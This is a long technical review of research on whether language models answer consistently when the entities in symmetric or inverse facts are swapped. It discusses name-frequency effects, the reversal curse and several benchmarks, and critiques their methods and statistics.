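Four models, four relations, three frequency ranges and two formats make 96 comparisons. In 86 of them, the models accepted more facts when the frequent entity came first. This was true of all 48 comparisons for marriages and siblings, and 45 of those differences were significant. The comparisons aren't independent, because the models judged the same facts and each fact appeared in both formats. Even so, such a consistent result across models from three developers is hard to attribute to chance.

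Counts from open training data may also be useful for models whose training data is secret. Nobody outside Meta and Alibaba knows how much Llama's and Qwen's training text overlaps with Dolma, yet Dolma's counts predicted which direction both models would favour for marriages and siblings.

Nine of the ten exceptions are border facts in Llama and Qwen. With the rarest places, both models significantly favored the order with the rare place first, in both formats. Qwen accepted 21.9% of the border statements with the frequent place first and 28.1% with the rare place first. He et al. say that Llama and Qwen follow a similar trend to OLMo, but their charts comparing the four models cover only marriages and siblings.

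The border results are evidence against a general claim that putting the frequent entity first helps. It didn't help here, and with over 12,000 pairs, this is the largest group in the frequent-to-rare set. The lean isn't stable either, since both models favoured the frequent place by about 2 points when judging statements about places in the middle range. People writing about borders may tend to name the smaller place first, as in "Monaco borders France", but this explanation has not been tested.

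The two OLMo models give little sign that size alone removes the effect of name order, though two models are too few to settle it. OLMo2-32B accepted far more marriages than OLMo2-13B, but its gap for the rarest group was wider, at 25.9 points compared with 19.1. The ratio was smaller in the larger model, which accepted 1.6 times as many marriages with the frequent person first, compared with 2.3 times for OLMo2-13B. In both models, the odds of acceptance (the share accepted divided by the share rejected) were about three times as high with the frequent person first. For siblings, the larger model had the larger effect on all three measures.

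### The same pairs in reverse

He and colleagues also report results for facts that Wikidata5M records with the rarer entity first. The pattern reverses, as the hypothesis predicts, which looks like a second, independent confirmation. For the rarest spouses, OLMo2-32B accepted 42.1% of these marriages in the recorded order and 66.4% with the more frequent person first.

It probably isn't one. He and colleagues say the two sets don't overlap, but nearly all symmetric facts in the full Wikidata appear in both directions. If Wikidata5M kept both statements, the same marriage would appear once in each set, and the tester would ask the same two questions again under different labels.

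The published totals point the same way. The table converts OLMo2-32B's percentages for the rarest group into approximate numbers of facts.

| | Recorded frequent to rare | Recorded rare to frequent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marriages | 1,005 | 1,064 |
| Accepted, frequent person first | 713 | 706 |
| Accepted, rare person first | 452 | 448 |
| Sibling facts | 1,707 | 1,711 |
| Accepted, frequent person first | 1,342 | 1,336 |
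| Accepted, rare person first | 1,152 | 1,158 |

Two separate samples of about 1,000 marriages would typically differ by about 20 acceptances, even if the model treated both kinds of marriage alike. These differ by seven and four. The sizes of the sets are also suspiciously close. In eight of the twelve comparisons, they differ by 21 facts or fewer, whereas they would typically differ by about 40 to 110 if Wikidata5M recorded each fact once, in a random direction. In the other four, they differ by 40 to 287.

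The overlap can't be complete, since the sets aren't exactly the same size. For siblings in the middle frequency range, OLMo2-32B accepted about 706 facts with the rarer person first in one set and 677 in the other, which is some evidence against a very high overlap. Identical questions should have produced identical answers because the temperature was zero, but He and colleagues chose each entity's names at random, so questions about the same pair may have used different names in the two sets.

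All this is an inference from totals, but anyone can settle it with the data that he and colleagues put on Zenodo, an archive for research data. Their code is on GitHub. The check is to write the two identifiers in each triple in a fixed order and count how many pairs occur in both sets. An overlap near zero would restore the second confirmation, while one near 100% would mean that the study has about half as many distinct facts as it seems to.

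Overlap would also undermine the study's finding that direction makes no significant difference when both entities are frequent. Duplicates and the mixed order of the names could each hide a bias, as with the 700 marriages between two famous people.

Two "frequent" entities can also differ in frequency, because the group has no upper limit. China and Luxembourg would both qualify on Chan and colleagues' counts, although "China" occurs 65 times as often. A fair test would remove the duplicates, put the more frequent entity first in every pair, and check whether the gap grows with the ratio of their counts. Until someone does this, we have no good reason to believe Ai2's summary that the gap "largely disappears" when both names are common.

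The main finding doesn't depend on any of this, because the 25.9-point gap for marriages comes only from the frequent-to-rare set, where the frequent entity always comes first in the forward question.

### What the study could not separate

He and colleagues included no false pairs, so the gap for marriages could come from a tendency to answer yes when a famous name comes first, rather than from a difference in knowledge.

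The twin-town results are hard to interpret without false pairs. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88.8% of the rarest twin-town facts with the frequent town first, about five times the share that OLMo2-32B accepted, although it has a quarter as many parameters. A readiness to say yes is a likelier explanation than greater knowledge of obscure town twinnings, especially as each fact had up to 36 chances to be accepted. High acceptance also leaves little room for a gap between the two orders, so Llama's small difference on twin towns may not indicate whether it knows the facts in both directions.

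Yuan He, who led the study, told Ai2 that the method evaluates whether models "truly understand a fact, rather than simply memorizing a particular phrasing". That is more than the results support. A contradiction shows that a model can't use the fact reliably in both directions, but a model that accepts the fact in both directions may only tend to answer yes. Ai2's article also says that the model's "confidence drops" when the rare name comes first, but the study compared how many facts the models accepted and didn't measure their confidence in each answer.

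The explanation that He and colleagues propose is also a conjecture. They suggest that frequent entities appear more often as the subjects of sentences, and that subjects usually come first, so a model sees more text with the frequent entity first. But they counted how often each name occurs anywhere, not how often it occurs as a subject. Their data can show that the gap is associated with frequency, but not that the position of names in the training text causes it.

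### Newer models

All four models are now old and small. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, and Ai2's model names date OLMo2-13B to November 2024 and OLMo2-32B to March 2025. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the study on a model released this year, so its percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current chatbots.

Chan and colleagues published the closest follow-up on the OLMo 2 models in November 2026. They asked questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil is larger, but the name "France" appears about three times as often in the training text. They presented every pair in both orders and tested OLMo 2 models in four sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, using copies saved at different stages of training. Early in training, the models tended to answer with the more frequent name. Later they tended to answer with the name in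 a particular position, and later still with the correct name, although not every phase appeared for every task and model size.

These questions have one right answer whichever country comes first, so they test something different from symmetric facts. Still, the results make it more plausible that name frequency and name order can each sway a model's answer. They also suggest a useful way to extend He and colleagues' study. Ai2 has published thousands of copies of its OLMo 2 models saved during training, so a tester could ask copies from different stages about the same marriages to see when the gap appears and whether it closes.

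The closest evidence on stronger models comes from Calderon and colleagues, who tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The leading models still did worse on obscure facts than on popular ones, often by more than 25 percentage points, when they had to answer questions without the original passage. When they saw the passage up to the missing name, they could complete almost as many obscure facts as popular ones.

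Calderon and colleagues found that reversed facts are no harder to recognise. This doesn't contradict the marriage results, because their forward direction depends on which entity a Wikipedia article mentions first. A famous entity may be on either side, so the effect of a preference for famous names could cancel out across facts.

Efeoglu and Paschke used the same Llama and Qwen models in their August 2026 test, but it measures reading, not recall.

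Repeating the full study could take as many as 13 million prompts per model, because its tables contain about 90,000 facts and each can be tested in two directions, two formats and up to 36 combinations of names. Finding out whether the main effect persists would take far fewer. A tester could take the 1,005 marriages between a frequent and a rare person, add the same number of false pairs, and ask about each pair in both directions using one name per person, for a total of 4,020 questions.

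## Results from other tests of symmetric and inverse relations

Other tests that use symmetric or inverse relations have produced scores from 0% to almost 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. Some make the model recall a fact in both directions, as He and colleagues did. Others supply the fact and check whether the model can reverse it, which requires no knowledge of the world.

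### Recalling the fact in both directions

Mruthyunjaya and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They mined relations from T-REx, a collection of Wikidata triples matched to Wikipedia text, instead of using Wikidata's declarations. A relation counted as symmetric if it had at least 50 triples and at least half of them also appeared in reverse, and eleven relations qualified. They found inverse relations in a similar way. Each model then filled in the blank in both directions, and they calculated an overlap score: of the pairs with at least one right answer, the share with both right.

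| Model | Symmetric pairs | Inverse pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 11.9% | 18.1% |
| RoBERTa | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| T5 | 8.3% | 0% |
| GPT-3 | 7.3% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4 | 38.2% | 15.3% |

GPT-4 did far better than the others on symmetric relations, but BERT, a much smaller and older model, beat it on inverse ones. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues cite this as evidence that larger models aren't always better, but it is weak evidence, partly because some of the "inverse" relations aren't inverses.

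The benchmark paper gives *instance of* and *has part* as an example of an inverse pair, but the inverse of *has part* is *part of*. Paris is an instance of a city, but "city" doesn't have Paris as a part. Mining can produce the wrong pair because the two relations sometimes link the same items. Monday is an instance of a day of the week, and the days of the week have Monday as a part. The benchmark probably contains other false inverses, since it covers 116 relations and all of Wikidata had only 110 properties with an inverse constraint in January 2021.

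A false inverse tends to lower the score. A model can answer one of the two questions correctly and miss the other without contradicting itself, but the pair still scores 0. The second question may also have many valid answers. "Paris is an instance of ___" is easy to complete, but any city could complete "city has part ___", and only "Paris" would be marked correct.

Even with true inverses, a score of 15.3% wouldn't show that GPT-4 connects the two directions at all. Suppose a model recalls each fact with probability *p*, and success in one direction has no bearing on success in the other. It gets both answers right with probability *p*² and at least one right with probability 2*p* − *p*², so its expected overlap score is

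*p*²/(2*p* − *p*²) = *p*/(2 − *p*).

A model that recalled 27% of the facts in each direction would score about 16%, slightly more than GPT-4 did.

BERT's lead may also rest on very few pairs, because the score appears to leave out pairs with two wrong answers. When Mruthyunjaya and colleagues accepted a right answer anywhere in BERT's top three guesses, its score on inverse pairs fell from 18.1% to 17.1%. If pairs with two wrong answers counted as 0, more lenient marking could not have lowered the score. If they counted as 1, a model as weak as BERT would have scored far above 18%. So each model's score covers a different set of pairs, those where it got at least one answer right. The smallest counts that give BERT's exact score of 18.06% are 13 out of 72. With only 72 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 28%, which includes GPT-4's score. BERT also had an easier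 test, since it got credit for its best answer over all the paraphrases of a question, while GPT-4 had only ten paraphrases.

Calderon and colleagues provide the best figures for stronger models. They asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Among the facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones without reasoning first. Reasoning raised these figures by about 12 and 19 points, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In the multiple-choice version, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions.

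The two totals give only a range for the disagreement rate. GPT-5 could have recalled anywhere from 9% to 43% of these facts in only one direction without reasoning, and roughly 2% to 12% with reasoning.

These facts come from ordinary text rather than declared relations. The reverse question also has a different kind of answer, a band instead of a club, and one kind may be easier to recall. A symmetric relation such as *spouse* largely avoids this problem because both answers are people.

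### Deciding whether the reverse follows

A tester can state the first fact so that the model doesn't have to recall it. In *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, Yuan and Vlachos (2025) turned Wikidata triples with 14 relations into 400,000 pairs of sentences. Given a sentence such as "Nibong LRT Station is part of LRT Singapore", the model had to decide whether the same sentence with the names swapped follows from it or contradicts it.

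RoBERTa-Large got 48.3% right, no better than guessing. After further training on as few as 48 examples, it got 100%. The task was easy to learn because the right answer depends only on the relation, so the model had to learn just 14 labels, such as "follows" for *borders* and "contradicts" for *part of*. It also got 100% when Yuan and Vlachos replaced the names with Wikidata's Q-numbers, so it evidently didn't need the names.

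Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, ran a larger version of the test on 18 models with up to 9 billion parameters and added questions about other properties of relations. Their results show how a model can pass by agreeing with everything. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta.

| Given | Second sentence | Expected answer | Accuracy |
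| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice is a friend of Bob. | Bob is a friend of Alice. | Follows | 99.7% |
| A is taller than B, who is taller than C. | A is taller than C. | Follows | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob. | Alice is married to Alice. | Contradicts | 0% |
| A is next to B, who is next to C. | A is next to C. | Contradicts | 0% |

The model answered "follows" almost every time, even when the second sentence described Alice as married to herself. If Yuan and Vlachos had tested only symmetric swaps, the model would have looked nearly perfect. On the largest version of the test, 12 of the 18 models recognised fewer than 1% of the contradictions.

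The answer key for the last row of the table is wrong. Three people at a small round table are each next to the other two, so the given sentences don't determine the answer. This error doesn't account for all of the model's failures, since the model also got every question in the third row wrong, where the key is correct.

### Definitions that reverse a relation

In *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2023) studied whether a model can follow a definition that conflicts with a relation's usual meaning. Their benchmark, ConvRe, has 17 relations and 1,240 triples. They left out symmetric relations, where the order of the names makes no difference. They also left out relations such as *native language*, because a person can have a native language but a language can't, so a model could work out the answer from the types of the entities.

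Each question starts with a definition. In the ordinary version, (x, has part, y) means that x has a part called y. In the reversed version, it means that y has a part called x. The model then does one of two multiple-choice tasks:

- Re2Text gives a triple with a blank and asks which of two sentences matches it. Under the reversed definition, (?, has part, hilt) means "Find an entity that is a part of hilt". The tempting wrong answer is "Find an entity that has a part called hilt", because a sword has one.
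- Text2Re gives a sentence and asks which triple matches it. Under the reversed definition, "Find an entity that has a part called hilt" becomes (hilt, has part, ?).

Flan-T5, a family of models from Google, comes in five sizes. The table shows their accuracy on Text2Re.

| Flan-T5 model | Ordinary definition | Reversed definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Base | 51.2% | 50.2% |
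| Large | 77.3% | 21.2% |
| XL | 90.6% | 17.8% |
| XXL | 97.8% | 4.8% |

The larger models did better with the ordinary definition and worse with the reversed one. The largest model chose the usual meaning about 98% of the time under the ordinary definition and 95% under the reversed one, much as if the definition weren't there. Its score of 4.8% with the reversed definition is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it doesn't mean that the model couldn't tell which entity was which. Qi and colleagues conjecture that training data biases larger models more strongly toward the usual meaning, and that this bias overrides the instruction.

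GPT-4 followed the same pattern, scoring 93.6% under the ordinary definition and 17.1% under the reversed one. Anthropic's two Claude models did not follow it; on the same reversed questions, the larger scored 56.6% and the smaller 26.2%. Accuracy also varied between relations. In a harder version of Re2Text, GPT-4 got 16% of all the reversed questions right but 71% of those about *hypernym*, the relation between a word and a broader one.

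Qi and colleagues replaced the familiar names with "relation R" to test how much the names mattered. GPT-4's accuracy on the reversed definitions rose to 56% on Re2Text and 51% on Text2Re, while it stayed above 94% on the ordinary ones. The familiar names therefore account for much of GPT-4's tendency to choose the wrong answer. But its accuracy with a neutral name was still little better than chance, so the reversed order itself also caused errors.

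Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 far more on Re2Text than on Text2Re. When Qi and colleagues gave it three worked examples and a reminder to watch the order of the entities, it got 93% on the harder Re2Text questions but only 53% on Text2Re.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. A model that ignores ConvRe's reversed definition may still give consistent answers about swords and hilts, so the test does not measure factual consistency.

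### Reading the direction from a sentence

In August 2026, Efeoglu and Paschke published a test that seems to contain a similar clash by accident. The test uses 5,457 sentences from two collections, FewRel and TekGen, and covers 27 inverse relation labels. Each question names two entities in a sentence and offers three relations: the expected one, its inverse and an unrelated one. They tested five open models with up to about 8 billion parameters.

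In the question about Niels Bohr and his son Aage, the expected answer, "child", conflicts with the prompt's description of that relation. In the reverse question, from Niels to Aage, the expected answer is "father", but the prompt describes *father* as "male parent of the subject", and Aage isn't Niels's parent. The answer key gives the role of the first person, while the descriptions give the role of the second. A model would therefore get both questions wrong if it followed the descriptions, but could get both right if it ignored them.

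It is hard to tell how many questions have this fault. If the key were reversed throughout and the models followed the descriptions, adding the descriptions should have lowered their scores. Instead, the average on FewRel with the original names rose from 42.5 to 46.7, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The models may have made little use of the descriptions, or the key may be right for many of the relations.

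The printed SPARQL query may be one source of the problem. It looks up every property that links the two entities, first from head to tail (the order in which the collection lists them) and then from tail to head. But both halves of the query return the entities in the same columns. For Aage and Niels, the results would list both *father* and *child* without showing which one runs in which direction. Efeoglu and Paschke say that they verified the directions against Wikidata, but this query alone can't do that. Recording the direction in each half would fix it:

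```
{ ?from ?prop ?to . BIND("head to tail" AS ?direction) }
UNION
{ ?to ?prop ?from . BIND("tail to head" AS ?direction) }
```

The new column must also appear in the SELECT line.

Some of the relations aren't exact inverses. TekGen's list pairs *cast member* with *character role*, but the reverse of "the film has this actor in its cast" is "the actor appeared in this film", which doesn't name a role. It also pairs *creator* with a relation for notable works, and not everything a person creates is notable. Efeoglu and Paschke say they don't require strict logical equivalence. That is reasonable for a test of reading, but a tester who wanted to reuse these pairs to look for contradictions would need to check them first.

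Their main question was whether the models did better in one direction than in the other. The table gives the average scores and the average absolute gap between the two directions.

| Sentences | Names | Head to tail | Tail to head | Average size of gap | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FewRel | Original | 35.0 | 54.1 | 30.0 | 0.00001 |
| FewRel | Invented | 33.2 | 49.4 | 27.9 | 0.0001 |
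| FewRel | Masked | 34.5 | 45.8 | 30.0 | 0.04 |
| TekGen | Original | 56.4 | 54.6 | 43.1 | 0.75 |
| TekGen | Invented | 56.9 | 53.1 | 42.7 | 0.31 |
| TekGen | Masked | 59.9 | 47.0 | 42.4 | 0.003 |

On FewRel, the models did significantly better from tail to head, even with the names masked. On TekGen with the original names, the averages for the two directions were nearly equal and the difference wasn't significant. The typical gap for a single model and pair of relations was 43 points, larger than on FewRel, but some gaps favoured one direction and some the other, so they cancelled out in the averages. As with McNemar's test, a non-significant result means only that neither direction was consistently better, not that direction didn't matter. Some of the gaps may be noise from relations with few sentences, and four of TekGen's 16 pairs of relations had no sentences at all.

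The very small *p*-value for FewRel also overstates the evidence. Efeoglu and Paschke treated every combination of model, relation pair and prompt version as a separate observation, which gave them 70 observations from seven pairs of relations. With seven independent observations, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test they used can't produce a *p*-value below 0.016. The difference may be real, but it could come from a few relations that are easier in one direction. Changing the direction also changes which relation is the right answer, so a model that tends to choose "father" over "child" would show a gap too.

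Some of the individual scores are too low for ignorance to explain, because random guessing among three options would do much better. When the prompts left out the descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.9% and 2.7% on FewRel in the two directions, and Mistral-7B scored 2.3% and 2.0%. A model would score near zero in both directions if it consistently read the question the opposite way from the answer key, or if the scoring program couldn't read its answers. In either case, the score wouldn't measure how well the model understands the sentence.

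### Facts derived by logical rules

Li and colleagues used symmetry and inversion to create new questions. Their software, Drowzee, started with about 1.6 million triples and applied rules for negation, symmetry, inversion and transitivity, and combinations of these. For example, given that Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami, it can derive that Murakami was influenced by Brautigan.

Drowzee compares the model's answer with the derived fact but doesn't query the model about the original fact. It therefore finds errors but can't distinguish a model that fails to reverse a fact from one that never learned it.

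Six models had error rates ranging from 24.7% (GPT-4) to 59.8% on 7,200 questions. These rates combine all the rules, so they don't show how often the models failed on symmetric or inverse facts specifically. Li and colleagues write that the symmetry rule "does not introduce new knowledge on its own". They used it mainly as a step in longer derivations and left it out of their comparison of the rules, in which transitivity caused the most errors. The lack of new knowledge is an advantage in a consistency test, because a model that has the original fact needs no further information to accept the reversed one.

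Drowzee also compares the facts in the model's explanation with the facts in the graph, so the error rates don't measure how often the yes-or-no answers were wrong. One question was whether Dmitry Karbyshev, a Russian general, and Louis Bernacchi, an Australian physicist, had taken part in the same war. Llama 2 correctly answered yes, but its explanation gave Karbyshev's birth year as 1960, which is 80 years too late. Li and colleagues present this as an example of hallucination.

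*LGMT* compares a model's answers with each other and includes more recent models, though it tests reasoning from given premises instead of recall. The model decides whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown, then decides again after the software rewrites the problem in a logically equivalent form. One of the 20 kinds of rewriting adds a falsehood that can't affect the result, such as "or five times five equals one". None swaps a subject and an object.

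GPT-5.2 changed its answer in 26.8% of 3,091 pairs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the most consistent of the six models, did so in 20.8%. Across the models, rewriting the conclusion or replacing meaningful terms with abstract symbols changed about a third of the answers, twice as many as changes to the premises did. The result for abstract symbols fits the ConvRe finding that GPT-4's answers depended partly on the familiar name of the relation. The prompts gave these models all the information they needed, so missing knowledge can't explain the inconsistencies.

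The false-alarm rate seems to be low. In an audit of 360 violations, only five (1.4%) came from a faulty rewrite or a misread answer. But an AI model screened the cases first, and people checked only the 54 it flagged, so the true rate could be higher. The test also missed many errors because the wrong answers were consistent. GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer to both versions in another 16.4% of pairs.

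### What each test holds fixed

What a difference between two answers can mean depends on what the tester kept the same.

| Test | Held fixed | Changed | Standard for a right answer | Recall needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues | The fact and the question template | Which name comes first | The fact in the graph | Yes |
| Mruthyunjaya and colleagues | The two entities | Which entity is missing and, for inverse pairs, the relation | The entity in the graph | Yes |
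| Calderon and colleagues | The fact | Which entity the question asks for | The entity in the source text | Yes |
| Yuan and Vlachos (2025) | The names and the relation | The order of the names | The logic of the relation | No |
| Yuan and Vlachos (2026) | The answer options | The relation and the logical rule | The logic of the relation | No |
| Qi and colleagues | The triples and the relation names | The definition of the relation | The definition in the prompt | No |
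| Efeoglu and Paschke | The sentence | The direction of the question | A label based on Wikidata | No |
| Li and colleagues | The source facts | The rule that derives the new fact | The derived fact | Yes |
| *LGMT* | The logical content | The form of the premises or conclusion | The model's other answer | No |

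## Finding out why the two directions disagree

A model that accepts Raul as Diego Maradona's sibling but rejects Diego as Raul's may have learned the fact in only one direction. It may instead be more used to sentences that start with the famous brother, or it may never have learned that *sibling* is symmetric. The wording may also have changed a borderline answer. Any of these causes could produce the same disagreement rate, so to find the right one, a tester has to compare what else each explanation predicts.

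| Possible cause | Prediction | Experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model learned the fact in one direction | It does better in whichever order its training text used | Train a model on invented facts in one order and ask in both |
| Famous names come first more often in text | It does better when the famous name comes first | Vary how often a name occurs, separately from the order of the facts |
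| The model hasn't learned that the relation is symmetric | It fails even when the prompt states the fact | State the fact and ask for its reverse |
| Wording or chance | Paraphrases in one direction disagree as often as the two directions do | Compare paraphrases that keep the names in the same order |

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested the first explanation by fine-tuning GPT-3 (training it further) on facts about invented people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Thirty of the facts always appeared with the name before the description, 30 always had the description first, and 30 appeared in both orders, which gave the model a chance to learn that facts like these are reversible. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on questions it hadn't seen.

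| Order in training | Same order in the question | Reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly a scoring effect, because a model is less likely to reproduce a description word for word than a name. The zeros are harder to explain by scoring. When Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description, the right name was not significantly more likely than a random one in any of 12 training runs, so there was no sign of even a weak link in the reverse direction. A dataset more than ten times as large didn't help.

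"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real people, asking it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 named them 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. When asked for a child of each parent, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, although one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Cruise when asked for her son.

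This second result is weaker evidence than the result from invented facts, which avoids two problems. The pairs came from GPT-4's own answers to the parent question, so they favour that direction. Most of the parents are also less famous than their children, so GPT-4 may have done worse in the other direction because the question contained a rare name, whatever order its training text used.

Both experiments asked the model to produce the missing name or description. A yes-or-no question supplies both names, so a model that has learned only the link from Diego to Raul could in principle use it whichever name comes first. The reversal curse should therefore lower scores more on generation tests than on recognition tests. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that most models had more trouble answering reversed questions but no more trouble recognising the answers. The reversal curse is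 a less natural explanation for the large gap He and colleagues found in marriage facts, because they used yes-or-no questions.

### Why next-word training works in one direction

Most language models learn by predicting each word from the words before it. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, show mathematically why this can leave the reverse fact unlearned. They simplify the model until it amounts to a table of scores. Write *w*(A → B) for the score that the name A gives to B as the answer. The probability of B is then

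*P*(B | A) = exp(*w*(A → B)) / Σₓ exp(*w*(A → *x*)),

where the sum covers every word *x* in the vocabulary.

Now train the model on one fact that runs from A to B. Training adjusts the scores to make B more likely after A. If *η* is the size of the step,

- *w*(A → B) rises by *η*(1 − *P*(B | A))
- *w*(A → *x*) falls by *η* *P*(*x* | A) for every other word *x*

Both changes are to scores that start from A. The answer to the reverse question depends on *w*(B → A), which starts from B. That score doesn't appear in the formula for *P*(B | A), so the training step doesn't change it. If all the scores start at zero and the vocabulary has 800 words, the model gives A a probability of 1/800 when asked the reverse question, even after the forward probability has climbed to nearly 100%.

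Training on other facts in both orders doesn't help in this model, because those facts change only the scores that start from their own names. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in one. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than random guessing on the missing directions.

In the simplified model, each name is a single unit that shares nothing with any other name. Real models represent names with overlapping sets of numbers, so a change to one score can affect others. The proof shows how the curse can arise, but not that every left-to-right model must have it.

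### Whether left-to-right models must have the curse

Later work suggests that the two directions needn't disagree. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, on 100 invented married couples. When the training text named each wife's husband but not each husband's wife, the model named the right wife 0% of the time. They then added sentences that contain no new facts, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy rose to about 50%, although the training text still had no sentences of the form "Bob's wife is Alice".

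A two-by-two table of scores, with rows and columns for Alice and Bob, shows roughly why this can work. Training tends towards tables with a small nuclear norm, which is a measure of complexity. Forward training requires a high score from Alice to Bob, say 1, and the simplest table that achieves this has zeros everywhere else. The identity sentences also require a 1 from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. The norm is then √5, or about 2.24, if the score from Bob to Alice is 0, but only 2 if that score is 1, so the simplest table now includes the reverse fact.

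The method is fragile. The more direct sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work at all, and models often learned to answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy also depended on the length of the names. It was close to 100% when each name was one token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads as a unit) but only 10% when each was three tokens, and names like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" are even longer.

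Ordinary training still produces the curse in newer small models. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that Gemma-3 4B, a Google model, scored close to 0% on invented facts when the questions reversed them. Leading models do much better on real facts. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 without reasoning had a gap of 9 points between direct and reverse questions. These results are compatible because a large training text is likely to state a real fact many times and in both orders, which can hide the curse. Facts that appear only a few times are more likely to appear in just one order.

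### Models that fill in blanks

Some models learn by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. To fill in "[blank]'s husband is Ben", such a model has to recover Ann from Ben, which is also what the reverse question requires. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) gave an early sign that this training helps with reversal. GLM, which learns partly by filling in blanks, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%.

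Coda-Forno and colleagues identified the part of the training that affects whether the two directions agree. They compared BERT-style models, which fill in blanks, with left-to-right models that first read a copy of each sentence with some words hidden. They then repeated the training without hiding the first name in a fact, so the models never had to predict it from the second.

| Invented facts | BERT-style model | Left-to-right model with hidden words | Either model, first name never hidden |
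| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models had to be trained to predict the name that the reverse question would ask for, as well as being given the text on both sides. This is good evidence for one-directional learning, because the facts stayed the same and only the predictions changed.

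They then examined the internal states of the models that could answer both ways. If a model stored each fact once, its states for the two directions should be similar, but the states were far apart. A simple classifier also couldn't reliably tell a fact and its reverse from some other pairs of facts. The models seem to have learned each direction separately, in which case one could be wrong while the other is right. However, the classifier might have missed a more complicated link between the two.

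Masked diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Dream, use blank-filling to generate whole texts, recovering hidden words in any order. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out a gap in the usual explanation. Training on "[blank] is B" teaches the model to recover A when B comes later in the sentence, but the reverse question, "B is [blank]", puts B earlier. In their one-layer model, B's contribution to the score for A is

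*α* × *w*(B → A).

The attention weight *α* measures how strongly the blank attends to B, which depends on their positions. Forward training raises the score *w*(B → A), which doesn't depend on their positions, so the model can also use it to answer the reverse question.

Jeon and colleagues tested this with a diffusion model on pairs of letters that it had seen in only one order. The model got between 34% and 56% of the reversed pairs right, depending on the length of the sequence, while a comparable left-to-right model got 0%. The diffusion model's score rose above 99% with a second way of encoding positions, but fell to between 12% and 28% with a third, in which the position of B affects the stored score itself. BERT encodes positions in this third way, which may be why Coda-Forno and colleagues found so little sharing between the directions.

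Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA, a diffusion model, on facts about parents and children, each stated in only one order. The probability of the right answer to the reverse question rose but stayed below the forward probability. A diffusion model can therefore still give contradictory answers, though probably less often.

### Famous names as subjects

He and colleagues suggest that famous entities appear more often as subjects, so a model is trained on more sentences that put them first. For family facts, the opposite is also plausible, because a text about an obscure person often starts with that person, as in "Raul Maradona is a brother of Diego Maradona". The training text of some models is public, so a tester could check which is more common by collecting the sentences that contain both names of a tested pair and recording which name is the subject and which comes first. A second count,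 over a sample of all sentences, would show how often each name is a subject in general.

| What the counts show | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Sentences about the marriage usually put the famous spouse first | The model learned the fact mainly in that direction |
| Those sentences are balanced, but famous names are usually subjects elsewhere | The model is more used to famous names as subjects, whatever the fact |
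| Neither pattern appears | The conjecture is wrong |

The first result would make unequal exposure a milder form of the reversal curse, in which the text states the fact in both directions but much more often in one. It would also allow a sharper test, using pairs where the text usually puts the less famous name first. If the order in the text is the cause, the gap should reverse for those pairs. If the gap still favours the famous name, order can't be the whole explanation.

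The second result predicts that the model will also accept more false pairs when the famous name comes first. But even a clear pattern in the counts would only be a correlation, because famous people differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as how much text describes their families. To show that position is the cause, the tester would have to train a model on text in which they control the order of the names.

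### Whether the model has learned the rule

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) had this kind of control in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* They trained BERT from scratch on invented facts, written as triples of meaningless symbols. The training text included both directions of most symmetric facts but only one direction of the rest. BERT had to complete the missing direction, and got 98.4% right. On a similar test with inverse relations, it got 87.2% right.

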